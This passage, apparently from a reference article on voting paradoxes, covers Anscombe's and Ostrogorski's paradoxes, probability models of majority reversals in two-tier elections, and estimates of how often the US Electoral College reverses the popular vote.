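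Some of their evidence comes from real votes. In the 1980 US election, a Republican president, a Republican Senate and a Democratic House won, but that combination ranked only fourth of eight among voters. In 1993 the House of Representatives passed both the budget and the North American Free Trade Agreement, but only 18% of members voted for both. Brams and colleagues also found a full example in the ballots of 1.8 million Los Angeles County voters, who faced 28 propositions in 1990. This example is less impressive than it sounds, because 28 yes-or-no questions have about 268 million possible combinations, so more than 99% of them must have had no votes.

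When issues are logically connected, separate majorities can contradict each other, which is called the *discursive dilemma*. In an example from the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager, three judges must find a defendant liable if and only if a contract forbade an action and the defendant did it. One judge accepts both points, another accepts only the first, and the third accepts only the second. A majority accepts each point, but a majority also rejects liability. Changing the voting rule doesn't easily solve this. According to the 2026 paper *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, when three or more issues are connected, no rule can always avoid inconsistency if it decides each issue only from opinions on that issue and meets some other basic conditions.

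### How often do they occur?

Mbih and Valeu calculated how often each paradox occurs, using the two-party definition of Ostrogorski's. They used *impartial culture*, in which each voter takes either side of each issue with probability one half, and *impartial anonymous culture*, in which every way of dividing the voters among the possible sets of opinions is equally likely. For three issues and a very large electorate, the frequencies are:

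| | Impartial culture | Impartial anonymous culture |
|---|---|---|
| Anscombe | 1/24 (4.2%) | 1/32 (3.1%) |
| Ostrogorski | 11/48 (22.9%) | 11/64 (17.2%) |
| Both together | 1/96 (1.0%) | 1/128 (0.8%) |

The right-hand column comes from Mbih and Valeu's exact formulas. For impartial culture, they had a computer list every case for particular numbers of voters. The left-hand column gives the limits as the electorate grows, which follow from a geometric argument. It uses the margins of "yes" over "no" on the three issues, and a fourth margin, the number of voters who mostly say yes minus the number who mostly say no. In a large electorate these four numbers follow a joint normal distribution. The issue margins are independent, and each has a correlation of 1/2 with the fourth. The chance that all three issues pass while most voters mostly say no is 1/192, because a set of mirror planes cuts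 four-dimensional space into 192 identical pieces, and this outcome corresponds to one of them. By symmetry, each of the eight possible outcomes on the issues contributes equally to the chance of Anscombe's paradox, which is therefore 8/192, or 1/24. The same method gives the other two figures.

The overlap is small because, with three issues, the two paradoxes can occur together only when the same party's position wins on every issue. This happens in two of the eight possible outcomes, which account for a quarter of the Anscombe cases.

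For more than three issues, Mbih and Valeu used only impartial anonymous culture and mostly ran simulations, usually with a million random electorates each. With 99 voters, Anscombe's paradox occurred in 1.8% of electorates with five issues, 0.8% with seven, 0.35% with nine and 0.16% with eleven. More voters win than lose on every issue, and as the number of issues grows, it becomes harder for all of those extra wins to go to a minority of voters. With four issues, the paradox occurred in only about 0.001% of electorates, because a voter must lose on at least three of the four to lose on most issues.

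Ostrogorski's paradox became more common instead. Mbih and Valeu conjecture that its frequency approaches 27% or 28% as the number of issues grows, provided that number is odd. An earlier simulation by Jerry Kelly had suggested the opposite trend, but Mbih and Valeu suspect that he calculated the frequency of Anscombe's paradox by mistake.

These figures are better for comparing the paradoxes than for predicting how often they occur. If every voter agreed with one party on every issue, neither paradox could happen, and real voters' opinions lie somewhere between that and the random opinions in the models.

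### When some issues matter more

Voters rarely care equally about every issue. Baharav and colleagues therefore give the issues weights, first using one set of weights for all voters and then letting each voter choose their own. A voter supports a programme if the issues on which it matches their opinions carry more than half of the total weight, and opposes it if they carry less than half.

Even with equal weights, finding out whether a Condorcet winner exists can be very hard. With an odd number of voters, the only candidate is the issue-wise majority, but with thirty issues it has more than a billion possible rival programmes. Baharav and colleagues prove that the problem is *co-NP-hard*, which means that no method can solve every case quickly unless P = NP.

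Their proof starts from a problem already known to be hard, which is deciding whether there is a programme that all n voters in a group prefer to saying yes on everything. The proof adds n − 1 voters who do want to say yes on everything. A rival programme can then win a majority only if all n original voters prefer it, so anyone who could quickly find a majority rival could also quickly find a unanimous one. This is a worst-case result, and a computer can easily check every programme when there are only ten issues. Baharav and colleagues also see an advantage in the difficulty, since opponents of the issue-wise majority may struggle to find the programme that would defeat it.

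Some conditions guarantee that there is no such programme. One is the *single-switch* condition, which Laffond and Lainé introduced in 2006. It holds if there is a way to arrange the issues in a line, rewording some as their opposites if needed, so that every voter approves an unbroken run of issues starting from the left end or the right end. Baharav and colleagues prove that the issue-wise majority is then a Condorcet winner for any weights that all voters share. They give a method for checking the condition in time proportional to the size of the table.

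With three issues, the condition holds exactly when at least one of the four pairs of opposite programmes, such as AAB and BBA, has no voters. The five-voter table fails the condition because voters 1 to 4 each belong to a different pair. Random tables with many voters and issues almost always fail it, so the condition is useful mainly where a single left-right dimension explains most opinions.

The other condition extends Wagner's rule. If all voters weight the issues in the same way and every issue has a majority of at least three quarters, no programme can beat the issue-wise majority. Only the issues on which a rival programme differs from the issue-wise majority affect the vote between them. The rival could win only if Anscombe's paradox occurred on those issues, and Wagner's rule excludes this because their average majority is still at least three quarters.

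When neither condition holds, a compromise always exists. If all voters give the issues the same weights, some programme agrees with the issue-wise majority on issues carrying more than half of the total weight and has at least as many supporters as opponents. The five voters could choose BBA, which gives up B's position on only one issue. Four of them agree with it on two issues out of three, and only voter 1 opposes it. BBA would still lose to BBB in a direct vote, so it has majority support but is not a Condorcet winner.

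These guarantees weaken when voters have different priorities. One of Baharav and colleagues' examples has 19 voters and three issues. Three groups of five voters each say no to a different issue, give it 60% of their weight and say yes to the other two. The last four voters say yes to everything and weight the issues equally. Each issue has the support of 14 of the 19 voters, or 74%, but 15 voters oppose a programme with a yes on all three. Changing one yes to a no isn't enough, because at least ten voters would still oppose the programme. A programme with a yes on only one issue wins by 10 to 9.

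Larger majorities of people don't fix this. With ten equal groups and ten issues, each group might oppose a different issue and care about it more than the other nine combined. Every issue would then have 90% support, yet nobody would support the whole programme.

Baharav and colleagues' version of the three-fourths rule therefore measures majorities by weight instead of counting people. The majority on an issue is the share of that issue's total weight that comes from voters on the winning side, and issues that matter more to voters count for more in the average. If this average is at least three quarters, Anscombe's paradox can't occur, even when every voter has different weights. In the 19-voter example, the average is only 53%.

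Measuring by weight creates its own problem. Suppose two voters say yes to issue 1 and give it 95% of their weight, while three say no and give it 60%. Everyone says yes to issue 2. On issue 1, "yes" wins by 1.9 to 1.8 in weight, but three of the five voters oppose any programme that includes it. A programme with majority support must therefore go against the weighted majority on issue 1, which carries 74% of the average voter's weight. Baharav and colleagues show that this figure can come as close to 100% as one likes, with only two different sets of weights. The single-switch condition doesn't prevent the problem, since this example satisfies it. Counting people instead of weight would avoid it here, because "no" would win issue 1 by 3 to 2, but wouldn't in the example with 19 voters.

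The problem is less severe when no issue dominates. If no issue has more than 10% of the average weight, some programme always agrees with the weighted issue-wise majority on at least 45% of that weight and has no more opponents than supporters. One can find it by dividing the issues into two groups of nearly equal weight and combining the majority positions in one group with the minority positions in the other. Either this programme or its exact opposite has at least as many supporters as opponents.

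## How likely is a reversal in theory?

The probability of a reversal depends on how likely each possible set of votes is. Theorists mostly use the two models of random voting from the previous section. For an odd number of large units with equal populations and equal weights, both models give a chance between 12% and 21%. But both assume that neither side starts with an advantage, and the chance falls quickly if one side does.

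### Two models of random voting

Under impartial culture, every vote is in effect a coin toss. In a large unit the tosses nearly cancel out, so the result is practically a tie. With a million voters, A's share lands between 49.9% and 50.1% about 95% of the time.

May applies impartial anonymous culture to each unit separately. In a unit with n voters, every total from 0 to n votes for A then has the same probability, 1/(n + 1). We get the same probabilities if we draw a random number q between 0 and 1 for each unit and let each voter there choose A with probability q. Sharing the same q makes voters in a unit more likely to agree. De Mouzon and colleagues calculate that two voters from the same unit agree with probability 2/3, while two from different units agree with probability 1/2.

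Real units differ from one another more than the first model assumes, but less than the second assumes. In the 2000 US presidential election, the Democratic share was between 40% and 55% in 32 states, according to figures from Feix and colleagues.

With three units of three voters, A can win two units and lose the overall vote only by getting 2, 2 and 0 votes, in some order. The same is true for B, so 6 of the 64 possible combinations of unit totals produce a reversal, a probability of 9.4% under impartial anonymous culture. Under impartial culture, A has a 3/8 chance of getting 2 votes in a unit and a 1/8 chance of getting 0, so the probability of a reversal is 6 × 3/8 × 3/8 × 1/8, or 10.5%. For five units of three voters, the probabilities are 11.7% under impartial anonymous culture and 13.2% under impartial culture.

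### Three large units

Feix and colleagues solve the case of three large units with geometry. Under impartial culture, let x_1, x_2 and x_3 be A's leads in the three units, measured in standard deviations. In large units these follow the normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. A carries units 1 and 2 but loses the pooled count when

x_1 > 0, x_2 > 0 and x_1 + x_2 + x_3 < 0.

The three leads are the coordinates of a point in space. They are independent and have the same spread, so the point is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin. The probability is therefore the fraction of directions that meet the three conditions.

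Those directions form a triangle on the surface of a sphere. One corner is a right angle, and the other two are arccos(√3/3), or about 54.7°. On a sphere of radius 1, the area of a triangle is the sum of its angles in radians minus π, which here comes to 2 arccos(√3/3) − π/2. Dividing by the sphere's area, 4π, and multiplying by six for the six ways a reversal can happen gives

3 arccos(√3/3)/π − 3/4 ≈ 16.2%.

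Under impartial anonymous culture, A's share in each large unit is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. Suppose A falls short of half by u in unit 3, where u is between 0 and 1/2. For a reversal, A must exceed half in units 1 and 2 by amounts that add up to less than u. The possible pairs of amounts fill a triangle of area u²/2. Adding up these areas over all values of u gives

∫ u²/2 du from 0 to 1/2 = 1/48,

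and the six cases together give 6/48 = 1/8, or 12.5%. The units don't have to be very large for this to be a good approximation. With n voters in each, where n is odd, the exact probability is (n² + 2n − 3)/(8(n + 1)²), which is already 12.4% for 21 voters.

### Why an even number of units is different

With five units, Feix and colleagues find that the probability of a reversal is 18.1% under impartial culture and 55/384, or 14.3%, under impartial anonymous culture. Of the 18.1%, all but 0.9 percentage points come from elections in which the units split three to two. The rest come from cases where one unit outweighs the other four.

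With four units, the probabilities drop to 1/24 (4.2%) and 1/48 (2.1%) because two-to-two splits, which occur in 6/16 (37.5%) of elections, have no winner and don't count as reversals. A reversal needs a three-to-one split in which the lone unit's margin is larger than the other three margins combined. If officials broke ties by tossing a coin, half of the ties would go against the pooled count, and the probabilities would be 22.9% and 20.8%, higher than with five units.

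Anscombe's paradox for three issues also has a frequency of 1/24 under impartial culture, because the two problems have the same geometry.

For a large even number N of units, the chance of a tie is about √(2/(πN)), which is still 11% with 50 units. Even and odd numbers of units therefore lead to the same limit, but even numbers approach it much more slowly.

### The limit for many units

One formula gives the limit for both models. Let x be A's share in a unit minus one half, and suppose that x varies independently between units and is as likely to be positive as negative, with the same distribution on both sides of zero. The pooled count depends on the sum of the x's, and the unit-first count on the sum of their signs. With many units, these two sums follow a joint normal distribution. Since x times its own sign is |x|, their correlation is

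ρ = E|x| / √E[x²],

where E means the average value. Two normal variables centred on zero behave like the positions of a random point in a plane, measured along two lines at an angle of arccos(ρ) to each other. They have opposite signs when the point lies in one of two wedges, each with that same angle. The wedges take up 2 arccos(ρ) of the full circle of 2π, so the chance of a reversal is

arccos(ρ)/π.

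- Under impartial culture, x is normal and ρ = √(2/π) ≈ 0.798, so the limit is about 20.6%.
- Under impartial anonymous culture, x is uniform between −1/2 and 1/2. This gives E|x| = 1/4, E[x²] = 1/12 and ρ = √3/2, which corresponds to an angle of 30° and a limit of exactly 1/6.

May found the second limit in 1948. De Mouzon and colleagues credit the first to Hinich, Mickelsen and Ordeshook, who published it in the 1970s.

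ρ depends on how unequal the leads are. Multiplying every lead by the same factor doesn't change it, which is why a model in which all units are nearly tied and a model full of landslides give such similar answers. If every unit had a lead of the same size, ρ would be 1 and reversals would be impossible, as the earlier formulas for the two margins show. If nine units in ten were one point away from 50% and the tenth was 30 points away, ρ would be about 0.41 and the chance of a reversal would be 37%.

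Feix and colleagues estimated the limits without this formula, using a million random elections for each number of units up to 100. Their estimates of 20.5% and 16.5% are slightly low but consistent with the formula. Under impartial anonymous culture, the exact probability is 4.2 points below the limit with three units and 2.3 points below it with five. The gap is roughly inversely proportional to the number of units, so it is about 0.1 points at 99 units.

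### The dispute over five units

Wilson and Pritchard recalculated these probabilities in *Probability Calculations Under the IAC Hypothesis* (2012, first published in 2007), using software that computes the volumes of many-sided shapes. They confirmed the results for three and four units under impartial anonymous culture. But for five units they got 61/384 instead of 55/384, and their figures for seven and nine units were much higher than the earlier ones. They concluded that a limit of around 16.5% seemed unlikely.

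Lepelley, Merlin and Rouet (2011) replied in *Three ways to compute accurately the probability of the referendum paradox*, explaining the disagreement and giving further methods of calculation.

Doubling A's share in every unit makes the five-unit case easy to calculate. The doubled share is a random number between 0 and 1 in a unit that A loses, and 1 plus such a number in a unit that A wins. If A wins k of the five units, the doubled shares add up to k + T, where T is the sum of five independent random numbers between 0 and 1. A loses the pooled count when this total is less than 5, which means that T is less than 5 − k.

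The probability that T is below 1 is 1/120. The probability that it is below 2 is (2⁵ − 5)/120 = 27/120, where the subtracted 5 removes the cases in which one of the five numbers would exceed 1. A wins exactly four units with probability 5/32 and exactly three with probability 10/32. Doubling to include B's reversals gives

2 × (5/32 × 1/120 + 10/32 × 27/120) = 55/384.

So Feix and colleagues were right. The inequalities that Wilson and Pritchard print have no upper limit on A's vote in the units A wins, so they include cases in which A gets more votes than a unit has voters. With three or four units, the other conditions happen to exclude such cases. With five units they don't, and the subtracted 5 becomes a 2, because only the two units that A loses still have a limit. The result is then exactly 61/384. The same omission reproduces their other figures:

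| Units | Wilson and Pritchard | With the limit restored |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15.9% | 14.3% |
| 6 | 4.1% | 3.8% |
| 7 | 20.4% | 15.0% |
| 9 | 27.0% | 15.4% |

With the limit restored, the probabilities for odd numbers of units rise slowly towards 1/6.

### What a national lead does

Electorates often prefer one side, and impartial culture can't represent this well. If every voter chose A with probability 51%, A would win practically every unit of a million voters, and reversals would disappear.

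Feix and colleagues therefore adapted the other model. They first tried the distribution of unit support that assumes as little as possible beyond a given national average. With an average of 55%, reversals became rarer only slowly as the number of units grew. But under this distribution, many units still voted overwhelmingly for the side that was behind nationally, which they considered unrealistic.

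In their preferred version, A's support in each unit is equally likely to be anywhere between 1/2 + E − D and 1/2 + E + D. E is the national bias towards A, and D measures how widely the units vary. Only the ratio p = E/D matters, because stretching all the leads by the same factor changes no winner. For three large units, the probability of a reversal is

- (1 + 3p² − 8p³)/8 when p is between 0 and 1/3;
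- (1 + 9p − 21p² + 11p³)/16 when p is between 1/3 and 1.

With no bias, the probability of a reversal is 1/8. It first rises slightly as the bias grows, to 13.3% at p = 1/4, because a small bias makes A more likely to win one unit heavily and lose the other two narrowly. That increase more than makes up for the drop in reversals that favour A. The probability is still 10% at p = 1/2 and reaches zero at p = 1, where A wins every unit.

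A lead reduces the chance of a reversal much more when there are many units. Feix and colleagues simulated 51 units with D equal to ten percentage points. When A's expected support was 52%, so that p was 0.2 and support in the units ranged from 42% to 62%, about 7% of elections were reversals. At 53%, or p = 0.3, about 1.5% were. With larger p and more than 40 units, reversals almost never occurred.

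These percentages are A's expected support, and the actual result varies around them with a standard deviation of about 0.8 points. Most of the reversals in the 52% case come from elections in which A does clearly worse than expected. When the actual result is known, the chance of a reversal falls even faster as the margin grows. With 51 units, no bias and support spread evenly between 40% and 60%, suppose the national result is t standard deviations from an even split. The joint normal distribution then gives a reversal probability of about Φ(−√3 t), where Φ(y) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below y.

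| Winner's share of the pooled vote | Chance of a reversal |
|---|---|
| 50.1% | 42% |
| 50.5% | 14% |
| 51.0% | 1.6% |
| 52.0% | practically zero |

The limits of 20.6% and 16.7% therefore apply only to close contests, as Feix and colleagues conclude. They point out that three of the ten closest US presidential elections since 1824 were reversals, while the models predict about two. This is weak support, because ten elections would include three or more reversals about a third of the time even if the true rate were 20%. Estimates fitted to US election results are a better guide to the US system.

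### Units of different sizes

Theorists have studied unequal populations mainly for three units. If each has less than half of the total weight, any two can outvote the third, so their exact weights don't affect the result. For example, units of 30, 30 and 40 voters produce the same winner whether each has one seat or seats in proportion to its voters.

*Referendum paradox in a federal union with unequal populations* gives exact formulas for three units under impartial culture, and uses them to show that seats proportional to the square root of population don't always minimise reversals. When no unit has more than half of the weight, the spherical triangle from the equal case still works with different angles. If s_1, s_2 and s_3 are the units' shares of the population, the probability is

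(arccos √s_1 + arccos √s_2 + arccos √s_3)/π − 3/4.

Under impartial anonymous culture, a volume calculation like the one for five units gives a simple result when two units are the same size and the third is c times as large, with c at least 2. The probability is then 1/4 − 1/(6c). With one seat for each unit:

| Population shares | Impartial culture | Impartial anonymous culture |
|---|---|---|
| One third each | 16.2% | 12.5% |
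| 25%, 25%, 50% | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| 20%, 20%, 60% | 17.3% | 19.4% |
| 1%, 1%, 98% | 23.1% | 24.8% |

Both columns approach 25% as the largest unit grows, because that unit then decides the pooled count almost alone, and there is a 25% chance that both small units disagree with it.

In *Probability of Majority Inversion with Three States and Interval Preferences*, Kaniovski and Zaigraev (2023) extend May's model by giving each of the three units its own range of possible support. They then examine numerically how population, bias and variability affect the probability of a reversal.

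### When the whole country moves together

None of the models so far accounts for the fact that voters in different units react to the same candidates and news. De Mouzon and colleagues study an extreme case, in which a single random q applies to every voter in the country. Any two voters then agree with probability 2/3, wherever they live.

This makes reversals very rare in large electorates. For three equal units with n voters each, de Mouzon and colleagues found numerically that the probability of a reversal is close to 0.1309/√n, which is 1.3% with 101 voters per unit and 0.013% with a million. They proved slightly weaker bounds on how fast the probability falls. They also report a proof by Kazuya Kikuchi that it tends to zero for any number of units, whatever their populations and weights.

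This result follows from the earlier comparison of mean and median, in which a reversal among an odd number of equal units requires 50% to lie between A's mean share and A's median share. Suppose national support moves up and down while the differences between units stay the same. The range of national support that produces a reversal is then exactly as wide as the gap between the mean and the median. So, if the gap is small,

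chance of a reversal ≈ probability density of national support near 50% × average gap between mean and median.

When q is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, its density is 1. The units differ only because individual votes are random, so the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. For three units, approximating the vote shares by normal variables gives an average gap of √(3/π) × (1 − √3/2)/√n. The coefficient of 1/√n is about 0.1309, which matches the numerical result.

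De Mouzon and colleagues also restricted q to a narrow range around one half. With 51 units of about two million voters each, the chance of a reversal reached 4% only when q stayed within 0.037 percentage points of 50%. That is far closer than almost any real election, but the model assumes that no unit leans towards either side more than the others do. Lasting differences between units keep the gap from shrinking as the electorate grows. If the average gap were half a point, and national support were equally likely to be anywhere between 45% and 55%, the chance of a reversal would be 0.5/10, or 5%, however many people voted.

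## How often does the US Electoral College reverse the popular vote?

In four of the fifty US presidential elections from 1828 to 2024 (8%), the candidate who lost the popular vote became president. Four cases are too few to give a reliable rate. Estimates based on state results put the chance of a reversal at about 5% for elections in general and about 40% when the popular-vote margin is under one percentage point.

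### How states get and award electors

Americans vote for electors, who then elect the president. Each state has one elector for each of its seats in the House of Representatives and two more for its senators. House seats are divided among the states by population, but every state has at least one, so no state has fewer than three electors. Washington, D.C. also has three, which, added to the 435 for House seats and 100 for senators, makes 538. A candidate needs 270 to win. If nobody gets 270, the House chooses the president, with one vote for each state's delegation.

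Congress capped the House at 435 seats in 1929, and the states' shares change only after the census every ten years. Each state also gets two electors for its senators, which favors small states. Wyoming has more than three times as many electors per resident as California.

States decide for themselves how to award their electors, and the Constitution doesn't require them to hold a popular vote. All but Maine and Nebraska are winner-take-all. Those two give two electors to the statewide winner and one to the winner of each congressional district. Electors have occasionally broken their pledges, but never enough of them to change who became president.

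### Four reversals and two disputed cases

The table gives the electors each candidate won in the states, ignoring the few who later broke their pledges. The vote shares exclude minor candidates, as in most research on the subject.

| Election | President (electors) | Popular-vote winner (electors) | Popular-vote winner's share | Lead in votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1876 | Hayes (185) | Tilden (184) | 51.5% | about 250,000 |
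| 1888 | Harrison (233) | Cleveland (168) | 50.4% | about 90,000 |
| 2000 | Bush (271) | Gore (267) | 50.3% | about 544,000 |
| 2016 | Trump (306) | Clinton (232) | 51.1% | about 2.9 million |

All four presidents were Republicans who defeated Democrats. The 1876 election is the least clear example of the effect of a two-tier count alone, because 20 electors were in dispute. A special commission gave all of them to Hayes on a party-line vote, just enough for him to win by one electoral vote. In 2000, Bush won Florida by 537 votes, and its 25 electors gave him the presidency.

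Some lists also include 1824, when John Quincy Adams became president although Andrew Jackson had more votes in the 18 of 24 states where voters chose the electors. But Jackson also had more electors than Adams, so the Electoral College did not reverse the popular vote. The House chose Adams because no candidate had a majority of the electors.

The 1960 dispute is about how to count the popular vote. John F. Kennedy is usually credited with a lead of about 113,000 votes over Richard Nixon. In Alabama, however, people voted for electors individually, and only some of the Democratic candidates for elector supported Kennedy. The political scientist Brian Gaines argues that more than 175,000 Alabama votes went to Democratic electors who opposed him. Subtracting those votes from Kennedy's total gives Nixon the national lead and makes the election a reversal. Miller finds this way of counting somewhat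 implausible, while Geruso, Spears and Talesara (2019), in *Inversions in US Presidential Elections*, consider the argument reasonable. No one can settle the dispute from the returns, because Alabama's ballot gave people no way to vote for Kennedy himself.

### Lincoln and a united opposition

Abraham Lincoln won the 1860 election with 39.8% of the vote, against three opponents. Miller found that Lincoln would still have won if a single opponent had received the other 60.2%, which was split between the Northern Democrat Stephen Douglas, the Southern Democrat John Breckinridge and the Constitutional Unionist John Bell.

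Lincoln won 180 of the 303 electors in 1860. He had more than half the vote in nearly every state he carried, so he would still have won those states if his opponents had united behind one candidate. He would have lost only California, Oregon and his share of New Jersey's electors, 11 in all, and won by 169 to 134.

Lincoln's votes were distributed almost as efficiently as the rules allow. He carried most of the free states with no more than about 60% of the vote, and he had few or no votes in most of the slave states. The states' weights favored his opponents, because three fifths of the enslaved population counted when Congress allotted electors, though enslaved people could not vote, and because turnout among eligible voters was generally lower in the South. So this reversal came entirely from the distribution of votes, and it would have been larger with accurate weights.

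Miller's assumptions are strong, since some of Bell's or Douglas's supporters might have preferred Lincoln to a united Democratic candidate. But Lincoln would still have won in that case, and the reversal would only have been smaller.

### Shifting every state by the same amount

Elections without a reversal also show how close the system came to producing one. Miller measures this with a method called *uniform swing*. He takes the actual state results, adds the same number of percentage points to one party's share in every state, and counts the electors again.

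In 1988, the Democrat Michael Dukakis lost with 46.10% of the two-party vote, having carried states with 112 electors. His closest defeat, by Miller's measure, was in Illinois, where he had 48.95%. If he had gained 1.05 points in every state, he would have won Illinois and its 24 electors, for a total of 136. Larger swings would have added more states, but with exactly 50% of the national vote he would have had 252 electors and still lost. He would have needed just over 50.08% to win.

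With a vote share between 50% and 50.08%, Dukakis would have won the popular vote but lost the presidency. Miller calls this range the *inversion interval*. The 1988 interval is 0.08 percentage points wide, the smallest in his data, which run from 1828 to 2008.

The interval was wider in 2000, but still small. Gore had 50.267% of the national vote. Bush won Florida with 50.005%, so Gore needed only another 0.005 points there. The interval therefore ran from 50% to about 50.27%, and Gore's result was just inside it. With the 1988 interval, the same national vote would have made him president. The reversal happened mainly because the election was so close.

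Miller repeats the calculation for every election since 1828 in which no third candidate won electors. The intervals average 0.76 points. To turn this into a probability, he treats the Democratic share as a normal variable with a mean of 50% and a standard deviation of 6.2 points. About 6.4% of elections then fall in any one-point band near 50%, so the chance of landing in an interval of 0.76 points is

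0.76 × 6.4% ≈ 5%.

The calculation has the same form as the one at the end of the previous section. Miller's estimates for different periods are:

| Elections | Average interval | Standard deviation of the Democratic share | Chance of a reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1828–2008 | 0.76 points | 6.2 points | 4.8% |
| 1952–2008 | 0.47 points | 7.0 points | 2.7% |
| 1988–2008 | 0.43 points | 3.7 points | 4.6% |

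The intervals became narrower over time, but from 1988 onward the elections also became closer, which brought the risk back to its long-run level.

The collection of intervals also gives a rough chance of reversal for each popular-vote share. The chance is about one half when the popular-vote winner has barely more than 50%, one quarter at 50.5%, one eighth at 51%, and almost zero above 52%. The model of 51 equal units in the previous section gave only 14% at 50.5% and 1.6% at 51%. Real states have very unequal sizes and lasting political leanings, which probably explains much of the difference.

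The weakness of uniform swing is that states never move by exactly the same amount. In the 1988 calculation, only a Republican could win through a reversal, but Miller notes that with slightly different state results, Dukakis could have been the one to win that way.

### Simulating elections that never happened

Geruso, Spears and Talesara, economists who worked together at the University of Texas at Austin, add the missing randomness. They model the vote share of one party in state s and election t as

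V_st = α_s + γ_t + X_s δ_t + φ_st.

Here α_s is the state's usual result, γ_t is a national swing, X_s δ_t covers swings shared by similar states, such as those in the same region or with similar levels of education, and φ_st is a swing in that state alone. Some versions apply the formula to the log-odds of the vote share, so that no state's share can go above 100% or below zero.

For each version of the model, Geruso and colleagues estimate the size of these swings from past results and then draw 100,000 random elections. Each draw gives a vote share in every state, which they convert into a national popular vote and a count of electors. The estimated chance of a reversal is the fraction of draws in which the popular vote and the electoral vote have different winners.

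They do this separately for three periods with stable parties and regional loyalties. They leave out the Civil War years and treat the first half of the twentieth century only as a supplement, because its many landslides provide little evidence about close contests.

| Period | Parties | Chance of a reversal when the margin is within one point |
|---|---|---|
| 1836–1852 | Democrats and Whigs | 39% |
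| 1872–1888 | Democrats and Republicans | 44% |
| 1988–2016 | Democrats and Republicans | 42% |

A one-point margin is a result of 50.5% to 49.5%, or about 1.3 million votes at 2016 turnout. Reversals can also happen at wider margins. A modern Democrat who wins the popular vote by three points has an estimated 15% chance of losing the presidency.

Eight elections, from 1988 to 2016, are far too few to show how 50 states and D.C. move together, since there are 1,275 pairs, each with its own correlation. Geruso and colleagues try many models because they don't claim to know the right one. Some have swings with fatter tails, as in the election forecasts of the website FiveThirtyEight. Others build each simulated election out of real state results, for example Alabama's from 1836, Arkansas's from 1852 and Connecticut's from 1840, which avoids assumptions about the shape of the swings. The researchers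 also try dropping the elections that were actual reversals, or giving all third-party votes to one side.

Across 109 estimates for the modern period, the chance of a reversal when the popular-vote margin is within one percentage point is never below 40%, and the median is 43%. For margins within two points, the estimate was about 30% in the first version of the study and 33% to 36% in the 2020 revision, depending on which part of the past century the data come from.

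The limited evidence from real elections is consistent with this. From 1836 to 2016, six elections had a popular-vote margin of less than one point, and two of them, 1888 and 2000, were reversals, or three if 1960 is counted as one.

When the popular vote is almost exactly tied, the average chance of a reversal is 50% whichever party the Electoral College favors, which helps explain the stability across such different periods. Suppose the Republican has a 65% chance of winning the Electoral College in such a tie, which is the modern estimate. The chance of a reversal is then 65% if the Republican is a few votes behind and 35% if the Democrat is, for an average of 50%. How quickly the chance falls as the margin grows can vary, but it has little room to fall when the margin is under one percentage point.

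Miller's 5% and the 40% found by Geruso and colleagues are compatible, because Miller's figure covers all elections, including landslides, while the 40% covers only those with a margin within one point. About one election in eight is that close, and 40% of one eighth is 5%. Reversals at wider margins add a little, and a version of the simulations based on 1964–2016 gives an overall chance of 5.9%. Miller's results are also consistent with the 40%, since averaging his chances of a reversal at different margins gives roughly 37% for elections within one point and 28% for those within two.

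If each election had a 5% chance of a reversal, fifty elections would produce 2.5 reversals on average, and four or more about a quarter of the time. The actual record is slightly above that average, but not surprisingly so.

### Which party benefits?

The party that benefits from reversals changes far more than the overall risk of a reversal does. In the modern simulations, Republicans win between 62% and 93% of the reversals, depending on the model. One reason is that Democrats have wasted votes by winning several of the largest states by huge margins. In 2016, Clinton won California by 30 points, New York by 22 and Illinois by 17. The extra electors of small states also helped Republicans on average.

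According to the simulations, the Electoral College favored the Democrats from 1872 to 1888. A Democrat who narrowly lost the popular vote would still have become president about 60% of the time. The Democrats controlled the South, where states got electors for their Black residents but kept many of them from voting through violence or laws, so it took fewer votes to win a Southern elector. In 1888, votes cast in South Carolina, where most residents were Black, equaled only 7% of the state's population, compared with 26% in Colorado.

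Yet Republicans won both of the reversals that happened in that period. This is consistent with Democrats having a 60% chance of winning the presidency when they narrowly lost the popular vote, but it is a good reason not to read too much into the fact that all four reversals favored Republicans.

Geruso and colleagues also simulated political realignments by shifting the margin in individual states or groups of states by up to ten points towards either party. Republicans won between 10% and 99% of the reversals, depending on the realignment. The chance of a reversal when the popular vote margin was within one point stayed at about 40% or above.

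### Would different rules help?

Miller recalculated past elections, giving each state electors only for its House seats. Two reversals disappear, because Gore would have won in 2000 by 225 to 211 and Tilden would have won in 1876. Harrison would still have beaten Cleveland in 1888. But in 1916, Woodrow Wilson, who won the popular vote, would have lost the presidency with 216 of 435 electors. Making each state's number of electors exactly proportional to the votes cast there has the same effect on these four elections.

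In simulations by Geruso and colleagues, removing the two Senate-based electors from every state makes the modern system fairer between the parties but barely reduces reversals in close races. When the popular-vote margin is within one percentage point, the chance of a reversal falls only from 42.4% to 41.6%.

Another option is to divide each state's electors in proportion to its vote, rounded to whole electors. Gore would then have won 12 of Florida's 25 electors in 2000 instead of none. Geruso and colleagues found that this could substantially reduce reversals overall, because a candidate with a clear national lead would rarely lose, but it doesn't reliably help in very close elections. For 1872–1888 it makes the system more lopsided, because winner-take-all partly offset the Democrats' advantage from suppressed turnout.

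Part of the remaining problem is that there are so few electors to divide. Congress could add electors by enlarging the House, which doesn't require a constitutional amendment. In 2000, Bush had 18 more Senate-based electors than Gore, counting D.C. as a state, while Gore had 14 more of the other electors. If extra House seats had been split in the same proportion as the existing ones, a House of roughly 560 members would have erased Bush's lead.

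Geruso and colleagues tested House sizes up to 10,000 seats, this time also removing the Senate-based electors and dividing each state's electors in proportion to its popular vote. With so many electors, rounding hardly matters. The chance of a reversal falls to about 1% overall and 5% when the national popular vote is within two percentage points, but it never drops much below 10% when the vote is within one point.

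The remaining reversals come from the use of census populations, which include children and noncitizens and go out of date. In 2016, the number of votes cast equaled about 29% of the population in Texas and 55% in New Hampshire. In the decade after 2010, Texas grew by about 15% and Pennsylvania by about 1%, but neither state's number of electors changed until after the 2020 election.

Most of these calculations keep the votes fixed, although candidates would campaign in different places under different rules. When Geruso and colleagues allowed for this in a simplified way, the alternative systems generally produced somewhat more reversals than they had with fixed votes.

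### From 2016 to 2024

The two elections held since these studies' data end were not reversals, but they show how quickly the partisan advantage can change. One common measure of this advantage compares the national margin with the margin in the *tipping-point state*, the one that gives the winner a majority of electors when the states are ranked from the winner's best to worst.

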